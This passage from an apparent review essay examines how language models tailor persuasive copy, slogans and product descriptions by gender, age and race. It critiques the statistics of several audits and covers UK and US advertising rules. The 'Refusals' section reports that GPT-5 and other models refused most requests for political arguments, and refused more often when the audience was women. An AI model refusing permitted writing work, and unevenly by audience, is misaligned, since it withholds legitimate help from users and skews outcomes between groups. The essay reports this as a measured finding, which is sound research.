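A positive D_j means that the women's texts had more of the category. Pauli and colleagues tested each one with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the paired differences lean in one direction more than chance would explain. They then added up the sizes of the 19 mean differences, ignoring their signs, to get the gender gap for a model:

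G = Σ_j |D_j|

All 13 models showed significant differences that fitted the stereotypes, with more communal language for women and more agentic language for men. The gap varied in size, and for personal messages it was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company. The team found no significant correlation between a model's average reply length and its gap, although longer replies leave more room for differences.

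G is harder to interpret than D_j. The scores for affectionate, communal, relational and liking all rise with warmth, so one warm sentence can add to G four times. Random variation also adds to G, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Suppose a model treats women and men identically, and the scores for pairs vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 150 pairs, each D_j would be about 0.065 from zero on average, and 19 of them would add up to a G of about 1.2. Measuring the noise floor would show how much of G is random. This matters most when comparing two models, since the one with more varied writing would tend to have a larger G.

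Two instructions in the study probably made differences easier to find. The models' instructions described them as skilled rhetoricians who know how to persuade different target groups, which encourages them to tailor the text. The judge was told to avoid a score of zero where possible and to pick one text even if the difference was minor. Neither instruction favours one direction, so they don't explain why the women's texts were warmer. But a marketer who types a plain request might get a smaller gap.

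#### Refusals

The refusals that led the team to drop three models from the political arguments were themselves unequal:

| Model | Refused when the audience was women | Refused when the audience was men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 refused 127 of 150 requests for arguments aimed at women, against 104 for men, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. The difference for Claude Opus 4.1 could easily be chance. A campaign that used GPT-5 would have found it harder to get arguments written for women, and a study that analysed only the completed texts would have missed this. Without a baseline of requests that name no audience, we can't tell whether GPT-5 refused because the requests targeted women in particular, because they targeted either gender, or because they asked for political arguments.

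#### How well the result holds up

The main checks support the overall pattern. A second judge model ranked the categories similarly (correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments), replacing gendered words hardly changed the ranking (0.99), and human readers agreed about the direction. All three checks used only texts from Llama 3.3. The correlations also compare only the order of the categories, so they would be high even if one judge measured differences twice as large as the other did.

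Seven volunteers rated the messages and 11 paid workers rated the arguments. Both groups saw the expected pattern overall, but raters often disagreed about individual pairs, with Krippendorff's alpha as low as 0.09 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A marketing team that reads one pair of ads may well miss a difference that shows up across 150 pairs.

The results for the personal messages are more convincing than those for the political arguments. Only 11% of the personal messages for women and 13% of those for men contained a gendered word, so readers usually had to judge by the style. In the political arguments, the figures were 98% and 73%. One argument against a carbon tax addressed the reader as a woman and mentioned single mothers, while the version for men was about jobs in male-dominated industries. Readers who can see the intended audience may let their own stereotypes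 influence which text they judge to be warmer.

Word counts give a rough check that doesn't depend on a judge. In Llama 3.3's political arguments, "family" appeared 62 times for women and 32 times for men, while "innovation" appeared twice for women and 27 times for men. "Empower" appeared 35 times for women and 4 times for men in the arguments, and 9 times for women and never for men in the personal messages. The "empower" counts match the direction of the empowerment result in the savings-slogan study, which used a different model and kind of text.

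Pauli and colleagues also tested 16 languages, though only with GPT-5 mini. They kept the requests in English and told the model which language to reply in. The categories that differed significantly did so in the same direction across languages. The gap was larger in Chinese than in every other language except English, and it did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak each language. To check the judge, the team translated the replies into English and scored them again. The ranking of categories stayed much the same, but the size of the gap for Vietnamese changed by about half, so differences in size between languages are less reliable than the shared direction.

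### Climate messages and the Persuasion Bias Index

Islam made a similar comparison for messages of about 50 words that encourage people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 each wrote one message for each of 16 minimal prompts, which combined a gender, an age group and a position on energy, making 48 messages in all. The longer prompts added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health, producing 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in all.

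#### Odds ratios

For the minimal prompts, Islam counted words from nine lists, such as agentic, communal and professional words. If E_m is the number of words from one list in the men's messages and T_m is the number from all nine lists, with E_f and T_f the same for women, then

odds ratio = [(E_m + 1) / (T_m − E_m + 1)] / [(E_f + 1) / (T_f − E_f + 1)]

Adding 1 to each count prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the words make up a larger share of the listed words in men's messages than in women's.

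Islam illustrates this with the word "driven", which appears 25 times among 500 adjectives for men and 10 times among 600 for women. The printed answer is 2.47, but (26/476) / (11/591) is about 2.93. The version that Islam published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same mistake. The mistake affects only the illustration, but someone who used the example to test their own code would think the code was wrong.

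Agentic words were more typical of the messages for men in all three models, with ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama 3.3 and 4.20 for Mistral. Words about home and family were more typical of the messages for women, with ratios between 0.40 and 0.44. The other lists were less consistent. Words about ability were much more typical of the women's messages for GPT-4o (0.33) and of the men's for Llama (2.66). Communal words were more typical of the women's messages only for Llama. Each ratio compares eight messages for men with eight for women, so a few words can change it a lot.

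The published ratios for age have a more serious problem. Islam's formula compares each age group with the other three combined, so a type of word can't be far more common than average in every group. Yet the ratios for warmth are above 1 for all four groups in all three models, and for GPT-4o they are 1.5, 4.5, 12.1 and 6.3. The ratios for coldness are below 0.06 for every group. Adding 1 to small counts can distort a ratio, but not enough to produce this pattern. The age ratios from the minimal prompts should be set aside until someone recalculates them.

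#### Persuasion scores

With the longer prompts, Islam had enough messages to score how forcefully each one tries to persuade. The Persuasion Bias Index has three parts:

agency = (H − L) / (H + L)

certainty = (C − U) / (C + U)

index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

H and L are the numbers of high-agency and low-agency verbs, as classed by a published word list. C is the number of words such as "will" and "must", and U is the number of hedges such as "might" and "could". A message with two high-agency verbs, no low-agency ones, one "will", one "might" and three commands scores 1 + 0 + 0.3, or 1.3.

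On average, messages for men scored higher than messages for women: 0.56 against 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.12 against −0.01 for Llama, and 0.23 against 0.17 for Mistral. The difference was significant for the first two models but not for Mistral. Splitting each gap into its three parts shows where it comes from:

| Model | Agency | Certainty | Commands | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 | 0.228 |
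| Llama 3.3 | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 | 0.125 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 | 0.063 |

Certainty was the only part that scored higher for men in all three models, and the difference was significant in each. Messages to women contained slightly more commands. The results therefore show that the models hedged less when writing to men, but not that they wrote more forcefully to men in general.

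Even that depends on which words count as hedges. Islam's list includes "can", so a line such as "Together, we can power our homes" gets the lowest possible certainty score if it contains no other words on the list. Most readers would find the line encouraging rather than hesitant. If the models wrote "together, we can" more often to women, the index would count that warmth as uncertainty.

The formula is also very sensitive to single words. Changing one "can" to "will" in a short message can raise the index by 2, as much as adding 20 commands. Agency is also undefined (0/0) when a message contains no listed verb. Only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's had an agency score. The published averages fit the formula only if the missing scores count as zero, so for most of Llama's messages the index measures only certainty and commands. Some of the existing scores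 also look wrong. In one of Islam's examples, "storms" in "We've seen storms worsen" is highlighted as though it were a verb.

Islam's follow-up study gives another reason for caution. When rewriting brought the index scores of paired messages closer together, models that judged the pairs for assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth rated the two messages as slightly more different than before.

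Messages to 18–24-year-olds didn't have the highest average index for any model, although Islam's summary describes messages to younger people as more assertive. The highest average was for people aged 45–64 with GPT-4o and Llama, and for those over 65 with Mistral. All three models wrote less formally to the youngest group than to each of the older ones. Only Llama showed a significant difference in formality between women and men, and it wrote more formally to women.

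The emotion classifier sometimes scored messages for women higher on caring. In Llama's messages about future generations, for example, the average was 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. But 28 emotion classes, two themes and three models allow 168 comparisons between women and men, and about eight would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Islam lists about 25 that passed. There is probably a real difference in emotional tone, but some of the individual emotions listed are likely flukes.

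#### Whether context widens the gap

Islam concludes that adding a theme and a region to the prompt makes the differences between groups larger. This would matter to advertisers, whose prompts usually include plenty of detail about the product and campaign. Testing it requires measuring the same differences with and without the added detail, but Islam scored formality, emotion and persuasion only for the longer prompts, so there are no scores from shorter prompts to compare them with.

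The word analyses don't provide the missing comparison, because they also changed between the two settings. Islam compared whole lists of words for the minimal prompts, but only the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of each gender for the longer ones. Searching hundreds of messages for the most gendered words will turn up striking ones even if the underlying gap is the same in both settings. Some of the nouns were forms of address, such as "guy", "bro", "lady" and "sister", which are bound to differ between the two groups.

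So the claim that context amplifies the differences remains untested. Testing it would take little compute. Running each of the 16 minimal prompts 28 times would give 448 messages per model, about as many as the longer prompts produced, and researchers could then compare the same scores across the two settings.

### Treating one group as the standard

Some direct comparisons use one group as the reference for others. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a method called Marked Words, based on the linguistic idea that English speakers often mention a characteristic only when it departs from what they assume. They may say "a female engineer" but just "an engineer" for a man, so "female" is marked and "male" is unmarked. The method compares each marked group with an unmarked one, usually White people for race and men for gender.

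For every word, a program works out the odds that it appears in each group's texts, with a small adjustment based on how common the word is overall. It then calculates

z = (log odds in the marked group − log odds in the unmarked group) / standard error

and keeps the words with z above 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word must stand out against both White people and men. Nobody has to draw up a word list in advance, so the method can find stereotypes that a list would miss, including flattering ones. In descriptions of imagined people written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, it picked up a habit of attributing strength and resilience to Black women.

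Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, applied Marked Words to product recommendations, a task closer to marketing. They asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products, with reasons, for each of 15 groups that combined five races with three genders. They collected 15 responses per group, or 225 in total. White people and men were the unmarked groups, and every prompt specified the customer's race and gender.

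The words typical of recommendations for Black customers included "hair", "oil" and "beard", those for Asian customers included "facial", "tea" and "rice", and those for White customers included "headphones" and "smartwatch". No words were significant for Latino customers. The gender results are unusable as published because the table and the text contradict each other. The table lists no significant words for women and eight for men, including "shaver" and "bluetooth", while the text lists none for men and six for women, including "headphones" and "smartwatch". The table of race results gives the same six words for White customers, so the mismatch may come from confusing "W" for women with "W" for White.

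Several of the race words also barely pass the threshold, such as "rice" and "masks" at 2.003. When a program tests every word in a vocabulary, some will pass by chance.

Choosing an unmarked group brings back a version of the assumption that direct comparison was meant to avoid. The calculation treats the two groups alike, since swapping them only reverses the sign of z, but calling one group unmarked encourages readers to see its recommendations as ordinary and everyone else's as the deviation. GPT-4o may have added headphones for White customers, or it may have replaced them with hair oil and tea for the others. Xu and colleagues could have found out which by asking for recommendations without naming a group.

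### Which models the evidence covers

These direct comparisons of persuasive text and product recommendations cover models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models Pauli and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. Islam's three models and the one in the product study are older. Wang and colleagues' study of ad relevance, which appeared in October 2026, also tested no models released that year; it used GPT-4o and a specially trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

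Comparisons of newer models on other tasks have given much less uniform results. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In one experiment, they showed each model sentences that a child might write, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked it to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically boyish sentences to girls more often than girlish sentences to boys, although the result for Sonnet was no longer significant without the control sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference.

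In a second experiment, the models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 rated abuse 6.10 on average when the victim was a man and 1.04 when the victim was a woman. Three other models gave the same answer whoever the victim was. GPT-5.5 showed no gender difference in one task and a very large one in the other, so neither result helps much in predicting how it would write a savings slogan for women.

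## Judging the kind of difference instead of its size

Suppose a bank's general slogan for a savings account is "Saving made simple, even on busy days." The bank asks a model for slogans aimed at people over 60 and gets two:

- Retiring in five years? Fix your rate until then.
- Saving made simple, even at your age.

The retirement slogan shares no words with the general one, while the other slogan shares four of its seven. A measure based on shared words would rate the retirement slogan as the larger departure from the baseline. But the retirement slogan gives customers a reason to choose the account, while "even at your age" in the other slogan suggests that older people find saving difficult.

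### The case for judging content

An advertiser who names an audience is asking for different copy. If the model returned its usual slogans, the distance from the baseline would be zero, but the request would have had no effect. So a large distance could mean that the model tailored the copy well, that it fell back on stereotypes, or both.

The kind of difference matters most when someone uses the distance as a target. Suppose that out of 100 slogans for people over 60, 40 mention retirement, another 10 are patronising, and the rest match the general copy. A developer could shrink the difference by removing the retirement slogans, which would cut the number of altered slogans from 50 to 10 but leave all the patronising ones.

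Under the third view, evaluators therefore judge what the difference consists of. Personalization uses a fact about the audience that bears on the product. Someone aged 62 is usually closer to retirement than someone aged 30, which affects how long they can lock their money away. A stereotype attributes a trait to people because of their group. Knowing that a customer is a woman doesn't tell the bank whether she lacks confidence with money, so a slogan meant to reassure her is based on a guess.

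Many cases are harder than these. If more women than men in some country are saving for a child's education, a slogan about school fees would suit more women than men, but would still be wrong for many women.

### Product descriptions on eBay

Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, judged the content of descriptions that models had written for eBay sellers. Before deciding what to count, they had people read the descriptions and say what was wrong with them.

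The team started with 10,000 descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written for listings posted in September 2023. Twenty annotators checked them for hate speech, stereotypes, exclusion and any other possible bias, with one person reading each description. The instructions told them to flag doubtful cases, and they flagged 7,527, including some that only said a product was "great for any baseball fan". That was too many for experts to review, so the team asked GPT-4o similar questions, which narrowed the set to 120. Four experts in diversity and inclusion or in testing AI systems for harmful behaviour then reviewed 30 descriptions each.

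Most of the problems the team identified involved gender, and they sorted these into six categories. To see how common each category was, they analysed 50,000 further descriptions from GPT-3.5 and 50,000 from a model that eBay had specialised for e-commerce.

| Category | Example | What the team measured | GPT-3.5 | eBay's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | A size 4 dress called "a great fit for most" | Clothing descriptions with a phrase of this kind | 10.1% | 14.3% |
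| Target group exclusion | Pajama pants "designed exclusively for men" | Descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories with a phrase of this kind | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Target group assumptions | A baby bottle "perfect for moms on-the-go" | Descriptions that mention a gender when the listing doesn't | 43 in 50,000 | 45 in 50,000 |
| Bias in advertised features | "Toughest" for boys' jeans, "flattering" for girls' | How well a classifier guesses the gender from paired descriptions | Over 90% | Over 90% |
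| Product–activity associations | Hiking for men's sunglasses, errands for women's | The same classifier | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Persuasion disparities | "Order today" | Calls to action for men's products, against women's | 27.0% against 21.5% | 24.2% against 21.3% |

The body-size figures are a good reason to judge the content of descriptions. Phrases such as "fits all shapes" appeared in 14.3% of the descriptions of women's clothing by eBay's model and 14.2% of those of men's. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 10.7% and 9.4%, a gap that chance could explain. An auditor who only compared women's and men's descriptions would have found almost nothing, but a shopper of any gender could feel excluded if trousers described this way didn't fit them.

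However, equal counts of these phrases don't show that the models treated women and men alike. The experts also noticed lines about showing off the wearer's "curves", which were specific to women's clothing but aren't on the phrase list.

The models made unprompted assumptions about gender in only 45 of 50,000 descriptions, or 0.09%. They linked dolls, jewellery and household goods such as microwaves to women and girls, and tools, flasks and beer signs to men. A distance measure would miss these cases because they are too few to noticeably change an average. But at the same rate, a site with ten million listings would have about 9,000 of them.

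#### The paired descriptions

Men's and women's clothes differ, so their descriptions should differ too. If "comfort" appears more often in men's descriptions, that may be because sellers list more sportswear for men. To rule this out, Kelly and colleagues made a second version of 50 product listings, changing only the gender. Each model wrote 500 descriptions for every pair of listings, or 25,000 in total.

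The team then trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in these descriptions, after masking gendered terms such as "boy" and "women". It predicted which gender each description was for with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing if the descriptions were split evenly by gender.

The accuracy shows that the models wrote differently for the two genders, but not whether the difference was objectionable. If a model always wrote "sturdy" for men and "durable" for women, a classifier would score 100%, and no customer would have reason to care. Classifier accuracy is another measure of distance, so the team also looked at which words indicated the gender. For one pair of children's jeans, "adventure", "toughest" and "lasting" indicated boys, while "dressy", "silhouette" and "flattering" indicated girls. The jeans were otherwise identical, so nothing in the listing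 suggested that the boys' pair would last longer.

The 50 products came from descriptions that the experts had singled out, so the differences may be larger than in typical listings. There was also no neutral baseline, because eBay puts all clothing in either a men's or a women's department.

#### Calls to action

GPT-3.5 included a call to buy in 27.0% of its descriptions of men's products and 21.5% of its descriptions of women's products, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. The gap for eBay's model was 2.9 points, and both gaps were statistically significant. None of the experts had pointed out this difference, but they had noticed that the descriptions often used stock phrases such as "order these jeans today", which led the team to count those phrases.

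Unlike the jeans comparison, this one used different products for men and women. A model might write "don't miss out" more often for branded trainers than for second-hand dresses, in which case the gap would partly reflect what people sell on eBay. Kelly and colleagues had 25,000 paired descriptions from each model and could have settled the question by counting the calls to action in them. Islam's climate messages are another reason for doubt, because they contained slightly more commands when written for women.

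Even if the gap is real, it isn't obvious who loses from it. Kelly and colleagues class it as worse performance for women's products, since weaker copy could cost their sellers money. But they also warn that persuasion can push people into buying things they don't want or can't afford, and by that standard men are worse off. It would take tests with real customers to show whether "order today" changes what anyone buys.

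### The objection that judges bring their own values

A clear advantage of measuring distance is that auditors who apply the same formula to the same slogans get the same number, whatever they think about gender. If they instead judge whether the slogans are stereotyped, they may disagree, and a company that dislikes a result can look for a more lenient auditor.

The eBay study shows how much results can depend on the judge. The annotators flagged 75% of the 10,000 descriptions and GPT-4o kept 1.2%, though they were answering similar questions about the same text. Kelly and colleagues attributed the annotators' high figure to misunderstandings, and one of them found no bias in 200 descriptions that GPT-4o had passed. But finding none in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would be about 110 of the roughly 7,400 descriptions that GPT-4o passed, nearly as many as it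 kept.

The team's later counts suggest the filtering missed many cases. At GPT-3.5's rates in the larger sample, the original 10,000 descriptions would have contained about 100 with a body-size phrase and about 190 with a phrase like "designed for women", yet only 120 descriptions of any kind reached the experts. Either the earlier stages overlooked many cases, or the team applied a broader standard after the experts had pointed out such phrases.

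One annotator and then one expert reviewed each description, so nobody can tell how often two people would have agreed. All 20 annotators described themselves as white. The experts might have had different concerns if they had worked in sales or been the customers these descriptions addressed.

Defenders of the third view can reply that measuring distance also involves value judgments, though less visibly. Someone has to choose the word list and decide whether to compare copy for women with the baseline or with copy for men. Treating zero as the best score also assumes that groups should get the same copy, which is a moral position and often a poor one for advertising.

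Auditors can make judgments of content easier to check by writing down what counts as a problem before generating any text, having several people rate each slogan without knowing which model wrote it, and publishing how often the raters agree. They need to correct that figure for chance, because two raters who each flag 10% of slogans at random will agree 82% of the time, mostly on slogans neither flagged.

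An auditor who judges the kind of difference first decides which features are worth counting. Size still matters, because a stereotype in 14% of descriptions is a bigger problem than the same stereotype in 0.1%.

### Checking copy against real behaviour

One way to rely less on opinion is to ask whether the copy matches real differences between groups. Suppose 40% of women and 30% of men with savings accounts are saving for a child, and a model mentions children in 80% of slogans for women and 20% of slogans for men. The odds ratios are

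real odds ratio = (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.6

odds ratio in the copy = (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 16

The model gets the direction of the difference right but exaggerates its size, with an odds ratio about ten times too large. A gap that would count as bias if judged by distance alone can pass this test. For example, a model that mentioned children in 40% and 30% of slogans for the two groups would be accurate.

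In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to guess from each person's Amazon purchases whether the buyer was male or female. The data covered purchases from 2018 to 2022 by 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States who said they didn't share their accounts. The models were right somewhat more often than not, with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.70 (1 would be perfect).

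The team then worked out how strongly each type of product was associated with women or men, first using the buyers' real gender and then using each model's guesses. They expressed this as the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so a positive number means that women were more likely to have bought the product. For some products the models got the direction wrong:

| Product | Real buyers | Buyers as the models classified them |
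|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lift kits | 2.28 | −1.04 to −0.45 for four models; 0.72 for QwQ |
| DVD players | 1.83 | −1.08 to −0.47 |
| Accessories for powersport vehicles | 1.49 | −1.10 to −0.56 |
| Medical supplies | −1.21 | 0.17 to 0.46 |

Luca and colleagues write that all the models linked lift kits to men, so the positive figure for QwQ may be missing a minus sign.

Random mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern. If a model misjudged 30% of buyers at random, the figure for lift kits would shrink from 2.28 to about 0.7 but stay positive. A negative figure means the models tended to classify the women who bought lift kits as men, as a stereotype about cars would lead them to do. Other items on the same lists may have contributed, because the models judged whole lists rather than single products.

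Surprisingly, women bought more lift kits, but some may have been gifts, since people who don't share an account can still shop for others. The team also tested many types of product and highlighted striking mismatches, so these four products are weak evidence of how often the models were wrong overall.

For an overall figure, the team listed the products associated with each gender and compared each model's list with the real one, dividing the number of products on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.57 to 0.62 for men's products and 0.46 to 0.50 for women's. Two lists of 100 products that share 67 would score about 0.5. But two random samples of real shoppers wouldn't produce identical lists either, and unless we know how much those would differ, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

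The associations that the models got right could also be too strong. Among real buyers, the log odds ratio for bras was 1.63, meaning women's odds of having bought one were about 5 times men's. When Gemma 3 classified the buyers by gender, women's odds were over 10 times men's. Part of this difference comes from the task, because a model that has to answer "male" or "female" will label nearly everyone with a bra on their list female, even if it assigns some probability to the buyer being male.

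Marketing copy can exaggerate a real difference between groups. If 55% of women and 45% of men prefer a slogan about security to one about growth, a model that always picks the slogan each group is more likely to prefer will write about security for every woman and growth for every man. Its estimates of the groups' preferences would be accurate, but the share of copy about security would differ by 100 points between women and men, when their preferences differ by only 10.

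Guessing a shopper's gender is also a different task from writing for a gender the user has named. A direct test would compare what the copy mentions with what customers in each group want to know. Someone would still have to choose which facts about customers to use, but wouldn't have to decide whether a mention of children is offensive.

One choice would be the language that sellers already use. Pessach and Poblete (2024), in *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, analysed text for about 8.9 million Amazon products that mentioned a gender or described the product as suitable for everyone. Text for girls' products more often mentioned confidence, compassion and empathy, while text for boys' products more often mentioned critical thinking, teamwork and problem solving. A model that mentioned confidence in its copy for girls would reflect how companies sell to them, but not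 necessarily what girls are like.

A true difference may still be one that an advertiser shouldn't reinforce. If women in some country invest less because banks have long ignored them, ads for women that leave out investments would match their behaviour and help to keep it that way.

### When equal treatment is the wrong target

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more broadly against treating every difference as bias. They define difference awareness as a model's ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently. For example, a model should recognise that a US shop that bans hats may have to let an employee wear a hijab but not a baseball cap, because the law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

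They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They also divided fairness tests into three types:

- Descriptive tests have a factual answer, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation.
- Normative tests depend on a value, such as who should get a loan, and their designers should state that value.
- Correlation tests compare outputs for different groups without specifying whether they should match the world as it is or as it should be.

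By this classification, most of the marketing copy audits described so far are correlation tests. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. An auditor could make a slogan audit more specific by first stating the value being tested, for instance that women and men should be equally likely to see the interest rate. The auditor would then count a gap in mentions of the rate against the model, but not a gap in mentions of retirement.

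To measure difference awareness, they built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half the questions in each set, the right answer picks out one group. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups the same. They calculated two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

In the half of the questions where the groups should differ, A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it treats them the same. D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when it should have treated them the same. If a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups should differ, and picks a group in 200 of 1,000 where they should not, it scores 0.6 on DiffAware and 600/800, or 0.75, on CtxtAware. A model that always treats groups the same scores zero on DiffAware,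 although it would look perfectly fair in an audit that counts differences.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new tests. Telling models to be unbiased usually worsened their DiffAware scores. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to the wrong answer. One of the prompts tested was the sentence Luca and colleagues used to discourage stereotypes about shoppers. In their study, it changed which products the models associated with each gender and slightly reduced accuracy.

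A bank that adds "avoid bias" to its prompt might therefore lose the retirement dates from its ads along with the patronising remarks. Nobody has shown that this happens with slogans, though, and multiple-choice questions about fairness are quite unlike requests for ads. The same model can also treat people too similarly in one task and too differently in another. GPT-4o often failed to distinguish between groups in the multiple-choice questions, yet it wrote more assertively to men than to women in Islam's climate messages.

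Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, on the four normative question sets. Their method has the model decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment before answering the question. It gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one competing method showed the model example questions from the same set.

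A higher DiffAware score doesn't prove better judgment, because a model can raise it just by distinguishing between groups more often. When Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that encouraged this, DiffAware rose and CtxtAware fell. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's first decision sometimes didn't improve its final answer. Still, the method would be easy to try on marketing copy. A bank could ask the model whether customers over 60 need different things from a savings account, check the answer, and then ask for the slogan.

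The values behind the normative questions can also be contested. One set is about whether there should be a greater effort to raise the number of Black or White Americans in an occupation, and it counts "no additional effort" as wrong where Black Americans are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark the answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise people to choose the sets that fit their own values, and not to average across all eight.

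### Two rules that judge content

Advertisers can't always choose their own standard, because regulators also judge what ads say.

Since June 14, 2019, the United Kingdom's advertising codes have banned gender stereotypes that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence". The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the ban, which is rule 4.9 in the code for non-broadcast ads and rule 4.14 in the code for broadcast ads. In a consultation document published by the ASA, the bodies that write the codes said that not all gender stereotypes are harmful or offensive, so a stereotype alone doesn't break the rule.

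The ASA's *Ban on harmful gender stereotypes in ads comes into force* gives examples of what the rule forbids and allows. An ad for new mothers must not suggest that a spotless home matters more than their emotional wellbeing, and an ad must not belittle a man for doing a task usually associated with women. But an ad can show a woman shopping or a man doing DIY, and it can feature only one gender if the product is for that gender.

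The rule was still in force in 2026. The ASA's *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) cites an ad that broke it by claiming that "even women can weld well". Deleting "even" would remove most of the insult but hardly change the ad's distance from neutral copy.

Under this rule, a bank could probably aim an empowering slogan at women, but not one that expressed surprise that women can manage money. The regulator could decide without seeing the men's slogans or the general ones. A large gap in empowerment words wouldn't count against the bank unless the slogans themselves were likely to cause harm or offence. The rule covers only gender, so it doesn't apply to "Even at your age".

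The American rule applies to credit, so it covers a bank's ads for loans but not for savings accounts. It is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The act bars discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. It doesn't bar discrimination based on low income or little education, two of the characteristics in the savings-slogan study.

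Until 2026, Regulation B banned statements, including ads, that would "discourage on a prohibited basis a reasonable person" from applying for credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed the ban in April with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which a lender breaks the rule only if it knows or should know that a statement would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

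Suppose a model writes "Great rates, apply today" for men and "Think carefully before you borrow" for women. Under the old wording, a woman could have argued that the ad discouraged her because of her sex, but now she would have to show that it implied the bank would reject her or charge her more, which is much harder. The CFPB also says that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage people outside the intended audience. A lender could therefore put more calls to action in its ads for men, as GPT-3.5 did for men's products on eBay, without breaking this part of the rule.

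The bureau also removed the "effects test", under which a policy that looks neutral could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. A statistical gap between groups is therefore weaker evidence under the new regulation, and the wording of each ad matters more.

The CFPB wanted to make clear that a negative impression among consumers isn't enough to break the rule. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the CFPB's change substantially weakens the safeguards against discouraging applicants. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the center represents the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers in a federal lawsuit against the change, filed on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over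 Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such suit. If the courts restore the old wording, an ad that is lawful under the new rule could become unlawful.

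## Whether copy with no named audience is neutral

An auditor who uses a baseline has to decide what neutral copy looks like, which a regulator applying the British or American rules doesn't, because those rules judge an ad by its own wording. Suppose a model mentions pay cheques in 60 of 100 general savings slogans, 60 of 100 slogans for people of working age and 5 of 100 slogans for retired people. If the general slogans are the baseline, the working-age slogans differ from it by zero mentions and the retired people's slogans by 55. The audit would flag the retired people's slogans as unusual, although they suit retired readers and most of the general slogans don't.

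The model in this example has a default audience, which is the group its text fits best when the prompt names nobody. Groups close to that audience score near zero, and all the others look like deviations. People who prefer to compare groups directly would therefore drop the baseline. Its defenders reply that a baseline only has to show what changes when the prompt names a group. The claim that naming retired people removes mentions of pay cheques is true whichever group the general slogans suit, but the claim that the model treats retired people unusually is only fair if those slogans don't already favour another group.

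### Recommendations when the user's race is undisclosed

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, looked for a default in recommendations. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The imaginary users wanted either a university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no clue to the user's race, some implied it through dialect or an activity associated with one group, and some stated it, as in "Keep in mind that I am Black".

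The team matched the recommended places to US government data and calculated

mean share = (1/|R|) × Σ_{r in R} (people of the user's race in r / all people in r)

where R is the list of recommendations. For requests that didn't disclose a race, they calculated the share for each race in turn. These are some of the results, in percent, with the undisclosed figure first and the figure for a stated race second:

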